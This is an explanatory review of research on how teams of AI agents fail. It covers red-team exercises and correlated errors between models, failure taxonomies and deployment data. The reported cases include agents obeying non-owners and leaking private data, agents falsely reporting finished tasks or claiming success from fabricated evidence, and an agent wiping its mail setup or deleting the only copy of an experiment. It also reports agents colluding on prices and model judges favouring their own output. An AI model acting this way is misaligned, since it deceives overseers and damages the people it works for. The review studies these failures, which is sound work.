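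The coordinator also has the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, which real users may not want to allow. Two companies whose agents book the same venue, for example, would be unlikely to share their budgets with one agent. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that agents that meet by chance may have no lead or extra guidance.

The team plans to release 74 of the scenarios, all except the three merge-queue ones, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Researchers outside the large laboratories may still struggle to repeat the work, because running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Two of the three researchers did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and the third is at the company, so Anthropic backed both of the most detailed studies of agents meeting as peers.

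### Two weeks of trying to break agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock instead of using fixed scenarios. Each agent had lasting memory, an email account and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents by chat and email, and the team encouraged these researchers to find ways to break the system.

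The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems and used computing resources without limit. Some accepted a false identity, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the agent's mail by hand.

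The project's website, Bau Lab (2026), also lists six cases of safe behaviour. One agent refused at least 14 attempts to slip it hostile instructions, and another taught a skill to an agent in a different software environment.

Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates, and their results can't be used to calculate one. Calculating a rate requires a count of comparable attempts, but participants chose what to try, changed their approach when it failed and could stop once it worked. A more persistent group would have found more failures in the same agents. The attempts were also not independent, because each agent remembered earlier conversations. Even if the 14 refusals had been independent, they would be consistent with an attacker success rate of up to 19% at the 95% confidence level. The ratio of ten breaches to six good outcomes is even less informative, because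 the researchers chose which cases to write up.

The design is suited to finding weaknesses. One breach proves that a weakness exists, and participants who are free to improvise may find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. The Mint article on normal accidents relied on this exercise, which is weaker evidence about agents that work unattended. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely took the initiative even when told to.

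### Simulated societies

Companies may leave agents running for much longer than two weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that the most important behaviour of autonomous systems appears only over weeks or months, and they built a simulated world in which agents run continuously. They work for Emergence AI, which sells agent software and so has a commercial interest in showing that short tests miss important problems. In its own account, *Emergence World*, the company claims that agents' behaviour drifts over time, that models from different families influence each other, and that some agents choose to end their own existence in the simulation.

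These claims describe what can happen in one company's simulated world and are hard to generalise. Agents in the same world influence one another, so a world with many agents is closer to one observation than to many. To show that time itself changes behaviour, the company would have to run the same world repeatedly, add new agents at some of the later stages, and compare their behaviour with that of agents present from the start.

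## Studies of correlated failure in agents built on the same models

Agents that run on the same model can fail in the same way without interacting. Two such agents may misread the same kind of invoice at companies that have no contact, whereas the Claude agents that colluded on prices could see one another's listings. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents persuade one another to accept an error, because a monoculture's weakness comes from how the system was set up. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents built from one base model all miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree.

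### Why redundancy fails

Suppose three agents review a company's invoices and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of faulty invoices get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the agents share a model that can't detect 5% of faulty invoices, each could still miss 10% overall, made up of that 5% and another 5% that it misses independently. But about 5% of faulty invoices would then get past all three, about 50 times as many as before.

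Adding a second reviewer cuts the share of missed faults from 10% to about 5.3%, and a third cuts it to 5.01%. Adding more reviewers on the same model can't bring it below 5%. Testing each reviewer alone would show a 10% miss rate whether or not they share a blind spot, so the company has to record which faults each one missed as well as how many.

The same limit applies when a company averages its agents' answers. Say N agents each estimate next month's supplier bills. If each estimate's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is

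s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s², and dividing by N² gives the formula. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero while r stays the same, so the variance approaches r × s². If one agent's typical error is €1,000 and r is 0.5, averaging three agents' estimates reduces the error to about €816, and averaging 100 reduces it to about €711. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 would reduce it to €100. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of agents cannot reduce the variance below that of two independent agents.

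### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Companies often choose the same model because it is the best one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can leave all of them worse off, even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

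For example, suppose two firms are choosing among three candidates who would be worth €100,000, €50,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own ranking is exactly right 50% of the time, the algorithm's is exactly right 53% of the time, and each is random otherwise. The table gives the expected value of one firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | €63,542 | €63,104 |
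| Firm uses the algorithm | €64,729 | €63,250 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up €292 worse off than if both had kept their own rankings. When the firms share a ranking, they both overlook a good candidate whom the algorithm ranks too low. A second, independent ranking gives that candidate another chance.

The theorem holds however accurate the firms' own rankings are, provided two conditions are met. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better on average when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

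The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's own ranking, the firm prefers its own, because it is independent of the rival's. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent between the two. But the firm would do better with its own ranking if the rival did not use the algorithm either, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. At that accuracy, both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, both would still gain by giving it up together, but neither wants to give it up alone.

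The theorem proves that such a case exists, but gives little indication of how common these cases are or how large the losses are. In the example, each firm loses less than 0.5%, and only if the algorithm is right between about 52.6% and 54.2% of the time. With a better algorithm, both firms gain. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) generalised the model and proved that the best achievable total is never more than twice what the firms' independent choices produce. They consider this close to optimal, although the bound still allows a loss of up to half the best achievable total.

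The result also depends on firms competing for candidates, since only one firm can hire each. Agents that review the same invoice do not compete for it, but companies still have the same incentive to pick the best model for themselves, and nobody is responsible for keeping the models varied.

### How often models make the same mistakes

How much safer it would be to use different models depends on how differently they fail. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

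| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The team also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of those ratings with the researchers' own. The models' differences from the human ratings were also strongly correlated with one another.

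More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the HELM leaderboard, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less (5 points) than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

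The study does not establish why more accurate models make more similar errors. One possibility is that models trained on similar data represent the world in similar ways, and Kim, Garg and colleagues cite other work that found such similarities inside models. Another is that accurate models fail only on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer is especially tempting. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible. A third possibility is that the answer key contains mistakes, so two good models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Under either of the last two explanations, human experts might agree on many of the same "wrong" answers.

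When two models are both wrong, a company that compares their answers will find that they match about 60% of the time, whatever the cause, and will see no sign of a problem. In the other 40% of these cases, the disagreement can alert a person. The company would also need to know how often both models are wrong, which the 60% figure does not measure.

### Agents that review agents

Similar errors distort the results when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the key to grade the other models on the leaderboards. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers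 were wrong.

A reviewer may also favor its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found this tendency in models that grade text. Unlike a reviewer with a blind spot, which fails to detect that €125,000 is wrong, a reviewer that favors its own output might keep that figure even with a clerk's correct one beside it. Copies of a model tend to produce similar output, so a copy that reviews another's work could plausibly favor that work too, though this is an inference from the finding.

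*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra reviewing the work might have questioned this, but a company shouldn't count on it without testing whether the reviewer would choose a person's better work over a copy's flawed work.

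### A market of language-model traders

Shared errors can do more damage when agents' actions change the conditions they face next. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using language models that trade a single simulated asset.

Before running a market, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They split each model's orders into the part that followed the gap, and so pushed the price towards the true value, and the remainder. They then measured the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

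The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to finance. Averaging the orders of such models, however many were used, would reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 to no less than about 0.010. This corresponds to an r of just under 0.5 in the formula for averaged errors.

In the market itself, copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The asset's true value was 100 at first, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. In every round, each agent saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The price then moved according to

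new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold)/N

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly orders move the price. Suppose δ is 0.5 and there are ten traders. If all ten buy four shares, the price rises by 2. If five buy four shares and five sell four, it does not move. All the agents see the new price in the next round and trade on it, which is how their shared behaviour feeds back into what they see.

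When the agents had accurate information, this feedback helped keep the price near the true value, and the price stayed closer as the researchers replaced more of the noise traders with language models. Once they had replaced all of them, the average distance from the true value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results differed because some models traded more cautiously. For a given gap between price and value, the Gemini agents placed the largest orders and the Sonnet agents the smallest.

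The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in every round, all falsely claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. Now the price moved further from the true value as the share of language models among the traders grew. With no noise traders left, the average distance was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. With neutral commentary, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet 4.6.

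### How far the result depends on the simulation

The paper's claim in its title that better models can create riskier systems combines two separate results. The scenarios suggest that more capable models behave more alike, and the market shows that agents who share false information can drive the price away from the true value. No experiment found that the market became less stable as the traders' capability was raised step by step.

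The closest evidence is that Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three traders, did worst under false commentary. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers repeated each false-commentary condition only three times. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so a model that follows instructions more faithfully would do worse in this test.

The market runs also never compared similar agents with dissimilar ones. Every language-model agent in a run used the same model and read the same false commentary. Even very different traders would have sold if they believed that commentary. The result is therefore good evidence about the danger of shared information, but weaker evidence about shared models. Giving each agent its own commentary, some too pessimistic and some too optimistic, would help separate the two effects.

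False commentary could distort prices more easily in the simulated market than in a real one, for several reasons. At full participation, the simulation contained no trader with independent information who could profit by buying the underpriced asset. The commentary was unanimous and never stopped, and the agents could not learn from their losses that it was false. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets have strategic traders and changing liquidity, which could dampen or amplify the effects.

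According to the paper's appendix, the behaviour shared by agents from all model families arose mainly because they started with the same portfolios. They therefore ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real investors start with different holdings, so this part of the correlation may come more from the study's setup than from language models.

The correlation between capability and similar behaviour has two weaknesses. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model can influence the whole result. The remainders also include sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views, because the researchers removed only the reaction to the gap. Two good traders who read the same analyst's report should respond similarly, and the measure does not distinguish this from a shared mistake.

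### Mixing model families

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Suppose one of the three reviewers in the example switches to another company's model. The new model also has a blind spot covering 5% of faults, and half of those faults are in the original model's blind spot too. The share of faults that all three reviewers miss then falls from about 5% to 2.7%, which is a large improvement for little effort but still about 27 times the rate for independent reviewers.

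The leaderboard data suggest a similar gain. For Hugging Face, the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues predicts that an average pair of models with the same company and architecture would agree on about 54% of the questions both get wrong. A pair that shares neither would agree on about 40%, which is still three times what random choice would give.

In their hiring simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, only about 20% got none. Not every rejection is a mistake, though, since firms that screened perfectly would also all reject the same 75%.

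In a second version, each firm could hire only one person, and the researchers compared the hires with human ratings of the applicants. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the newest model from each of several developers, although these models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. A company that wants variety should therefore choose among good models, because a weak model chosen only for being different may hurt results more than its variety helps.

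Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour, because pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than other pairs. But their paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The test also compared different models from one company, whereas most teams that lack variety use copies of a single model.

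Their appendix models mixing more usefully by dividing the remainder in an agent's behaviour into three parts: one from its model family, one from circumstances all agents share, and one unique to the agent. If these account for 40%, 20% and 40% of the variance, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.6, and two from different families 0.2. In a large population split evenly among k families, the average correlation is 0.2 + 0.4/k, or 0.4 with two families and 0.3 with four. It never falls below 0.2, because mixing families does not remove the effect of shared circumstances such as a common news feed. The true average may be higher, because the calculation assumes that the family-specific parts are independent, while the researchers' own scenarios suggest that capable models from different companies behave alike.

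Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that companies could all use the same system and still keep a variety of algorithms, by combining them into a single "ensemble". They note that the ensemble could perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. This is an argument against treating a shared system as bad in itself, though the ensemble still needs different algorithms inside it.

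*The Self-Driving Portfolio*, by Altbridge co-founders Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), describes a system of 44 agents that decides how an institution should divide its money among types of investment. Twenty-one of the agents build portfolios by different methods, then review and vote on one another's proposals. Ang and colleagues warn that if all the agents share a base model, their correlated errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". They recommend using several model families, and suggest rerunning the system with a mixture of them as a test.

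Yet some of the system's shared errors would remain after the change. All the agents that forecast returns, whichever models they use, rely on a single agent's judgment of the state of the economy. In the example run, the agent that made the final decision also gave more weight to portfolios close to the average of all 21, which can reduce independent errors but preserves shared ones. One agent was assigned to propose a portfolio unlike the others, and the other agents ranked that portfolio last.

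Ang and colleagues also recommend combining language models with ordinary programs that do not use one. Their portfolio methods already work this way, so the risk lies mainly in the agents' judgements. An invoice team could add a program that compares each payment with the original purchase order. It would stop the €125,000 payment even if every model in the team had misread the invoice.

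## Analyses of recorded failed runs

To learn which errors agents make when no one has planted one, researchers collect traces of failed runs, read them and classify the errors. This is slow because they have to decide what information each agent had at each step and what it should have done instead.

### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the best-known classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and built categories from what they saw instead of starting with a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in rounds of five. After each round, they discussed disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement averaged 0.88 (Cohen's kappa) by the end, but they had spent about ten hours settling their differences, so newcomers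 given the same definitions would probably agree less.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Its agreement with human labels in a test was 0.77.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%) |
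| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures o1 labelled. They do not mean that agents repeat steps in 15.7% of runs. The percentages differ between versions of the paper, so figures quoted elsewhere may not match these.

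Many of the common failure modes, such as repeating steps, could also happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent require at least two agents, and together they make up less than 3% of the total. In one case of withholding, an agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervisor what kind of username the service required. The supervisor did not ask, and its logins kept failing.

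The paper also reports that the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates come from runs with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models. Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates cannot be compared directly because the frameworks attempted different benchmarks. A framework with a high rate may have had harder tasks.

The best evidence that design matters comes from two changes the researchers made to ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents. Giving the chief-executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. The benchmark has only 30 programming tasks, so the larger gain is about five tasks.

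### The search for a decisive step

MAST classifies failures by type but does not identify the agent or step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for identifying both. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web research or other tools. In 126 of them, a program had assembled the team of agents. The other 58 used Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of an orchestrator and four specialists.

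Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three expert annotators identified these errors by judgement, without rerunning the tasks to test the corrections. They spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them, which they settled by discussion.

Picking the earliest mistake is also a convention. In the invoice case, the payment would have stopped if the reader had entered the right amount, if the payer had opened the invoice, or if the orchestrator had compared the amount with the invoice before approving it. This definition traces the failure to the reader, but a company might find it cheaper to change the payer.

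Experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, if a team of agents tries to answer a question by writing code, an expert who expected a web search will blame that decision, while one who finds it reasonable will look for a later mistake. Agreement was higher in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for which agent was at fault and 0.64 for which step.

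### Early faults and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues, at Villanova, argue that labelling a failure or identifying the responsible agent leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. The 44 runs they labelled "incorrect verification", one of the MAST modes, had five kinds of origin. In some, the verifier approved an invented fact, and in others it checked the answer to the wrong question. They therefore recorded where each error entered, how it spread, what contradicted it and how the agents responded.

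The study covers 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the MAST traces. Anthropic's Claude annotated them, with a fresh copy reading each trace in full and giving step numbers that others could check. The study's running example, the agent that renamed its account after a colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply, comes from a separate collection.

In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications. For example, some agents passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In ten runs, the manager garbled or replaced the task when handing it to the team, so the agents never saw the real question.

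The median is early partly because the annotator had to record the earliest fault that led to the failure. Many runs were also short. A typical run by an automatically assembled team lasted nine or ten steps, so 18% of the way through is about the second step.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent acted on it. The agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

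An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and in some of these nothing had clearly flagged the error. No response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

That result provides little evidence about the recovery rate in the three-state model, because the study includes only failed runs. Suppose 100 runs each contain one serious error, and the agents fix it in 80 of them and succeed. The other 20 fail, and a researcher who reads only those 20 will find no successful repairs.

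Wang and colleagues also judged which remedies could have helped. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. An independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of runs. These are judgements, because nobody reran the tasks with the remedies in place.

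No person has systematically checked Claude's annotations. The closest test is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When. The step Claude marked as the origin was the same as the human-labelled decisive error in 40 of 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. The earlier origins are not necessarily mistakes, because a false belief can enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

### Answers that no agent wrote

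In Magentic-One, the orchestrator regularly asks its model to update a record of the team's progress. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs they annotated (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected this request and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

This is the study's most reliable finding because it comes from a simple text search of all 184 Who&When traces and does not depend on Claude's judgement. The search found no such crash in the other 126 runs.

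For the 25 runs with a substitute answer, human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, in 21. Some of these labels may be right, since the browsing agent could have made an error that spoiled the answer before the crash. But a developer who relied on them would try to improve the browsing agent and leave the crash unfixed.

The 45% reflects one provider's filter and one experimental script, so it is not a general rate of harness failure. Other studies leave such failures out. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on 240 command-line tasks, with seven models and three harnesses. Of the 5,040 combinations of task, model and harness, 1,197 (24%) ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems. Zhao and colleagues reasonably excluded these because they wanted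 to study how agents behave, but a company using the same software would experience those failures too.

### What successful runs add

Zhao and colleagues kept 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked every failed run. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The labels placed the decisive error at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step.

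In one failed run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The problem first showed at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

Of the successful runs, 71% (about 433) contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. If every failed run also contained a serious error, agents overcame their errors in about 27% of the runs that had any.

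*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task 30.5% of the time. Both studies took many of their traces from the same public collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

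Recovery varied widely with the kind of work. After a mistake, software-engineering agents completed the task 72% of the time, although their own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but completed the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from software tests, which expose errors and confirm repairs. They call the recovery findings directional because they rest on smaller samples. If feedback explains the difference, agents that pay invoices should recover less often than agents that write code, unless they have an equivalent way to check their work.

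Zhao and colleagues also compared how agents responded to signs of error, which appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This supports the Villanova finding about ignored evidence, but the comparison favours the successful runs because they never reached a point of no recovery, so their agents had the whole run to respond. In a typical failed run, the first visible sign came only after that point.

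Contrary evidence is also much easier to recognise once a run has failed. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were beyond recovery and flagged fewer than 9% of failures while they could still be recovered. The 72% in the Villanova study is therefore not the share of failures that a monitor could have prevented.

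Zhao and colleagues report that in 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually after the run could no longer be recovered. A run that passes its test can also do damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so a collection of failed runs would not include it.

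### From a trace to a cause

Rahman and colleagues found that mistakes come in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The same pattern can appear when no mistake causes another, so clustering by itself is not strong evidence that errors compound.

Wrong steps can cluster in recorded runs because some tasks are harder than others, even if no mistake causes another. Suppose all runs are equally long, and an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in nine out of every ten runs and half of its steps wrong in the tenth, because that task is too hard for it. Within each run, the mistakes are independent. Across all runs, a step is wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, because most wrong steps come from the hard task. These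 figures are close to the ones for software engineering. Real mistakes probably do cause some of the later ones, but the evidence comes from experiments that planted errors in a model's history. To separate the two explanations in recorded runs, researchers would need to compare repeated attempts at the same task.

Rahman and colleagues found no decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs they studied. In those runs, the failure built up gradually. A method that has to attribute every failure to a single step will therefore pick out a step in such runs even though none was decisive.

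Researchers can test whether a suspected step caused a failure by correcting the mistake and rerunning the task from that step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes this as a reporting standard for any claim that something in a run's history caused its failure. One rerun is rarely enough, because an agent that succeeds half the time may succeed on the second attempt with nothing changed. Researchers therefore need repeated reruns both with and without the correction.

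*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by whether acting on them changes the outcome, and lists several earlier methods that also use replay. It cautions that an intervention can work without addressing the earliest cause. Making the payer open the invoice would have stopped the €125,000 payment, but the reader would still misread decimal points.

Planting errors takes less work than other ways of obtaining runs with a known cause, but planted errors can be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three benchmarks, two of which contain planted errors. In one of these two, a simple classifier that looked at each step separately found the planted error in all 311 runs of a household-task agent. In the other, a similar classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural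 ones. A diagnostic tool that does well on planted errors may therefore do badly on natural ones.

Models are still unreliable at finding naturally occurring errors in long runs. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Rahman and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best scores for locating the first mistake were 27% in software engineering and 32% in computer use. According to In and colleagues, such scores are too harsh because they accept only one answer where experts would accept several. Model unreliability and the possibility of several valid answers are both reasons for caution about the Villanova results, which depend on one model's choice of a single origin for each failure.

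## Usage data and incident reports from deployed agents

Most of the failed runs that researchers have analysed come from benchmarks, where nobody loses money and the researchers choose the tasks. Data from agents in ordinary use do not have these limitations, but few organisations besides AI laboratories can collect them on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents such data from late 2025 and early 2026.

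### How long agents work alone

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers, but it doesn't show complete runs because Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong together. Anthropic also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, though most of them concern software.

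For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the data, so Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. It also judged whether the agent had a safeguard, whether a human took part and whether the action was irreversible.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users giving the agent more freedom and harder tasks.

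A longer turn gives an early mistake more time to affect later steps before anyone checks the work, but turn length alone does not show whether that happens. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as rated by Claude itself, doubled.

Experienced users also supervised Claude Code differently. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That can work well if damage happens slowly enough for someone to notice.

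### What 0.8% means

On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Anthropic treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The figures could also miss some oversight, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work in ways Anthropic cannot see. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so people were less involved where an early mistake could affect the most later work.

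At a rate of 0.8%, a million tool calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. Most are presumably harmless, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and some may have occurred only in tests. If one in 100 of these actions were a mistake, a made-up rate used only for illustration, there would be 80 irreversible mistakes per million calls.

Even if only 0.8% of calls take an irreversible action, the risk adds up over a long task. If these actions occurred independently, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. In practice they probably cluster in agents that send messages or payments, which would leave many runs with none and a few with dozens.

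If irreversible actions got the same oversight as all others, nobody oversaw 27% of them, or about 2,200 per million calls. The figures do not show whether this is true. Companies may guard irreversible actions more closely, or the agents sending thousands of emails may be the ones nobody watches.

### Why single calls cannot reveal a cascade

In the invoice team, the reader agent enters €125,000 in the ledger, which is a reversible, low-risk call. The payer agent then looks at the ledger, which is harmless, and makes the payment. The payment is irreversible, but it matches the ledger, as every correct payment does. Someone who rated each call separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

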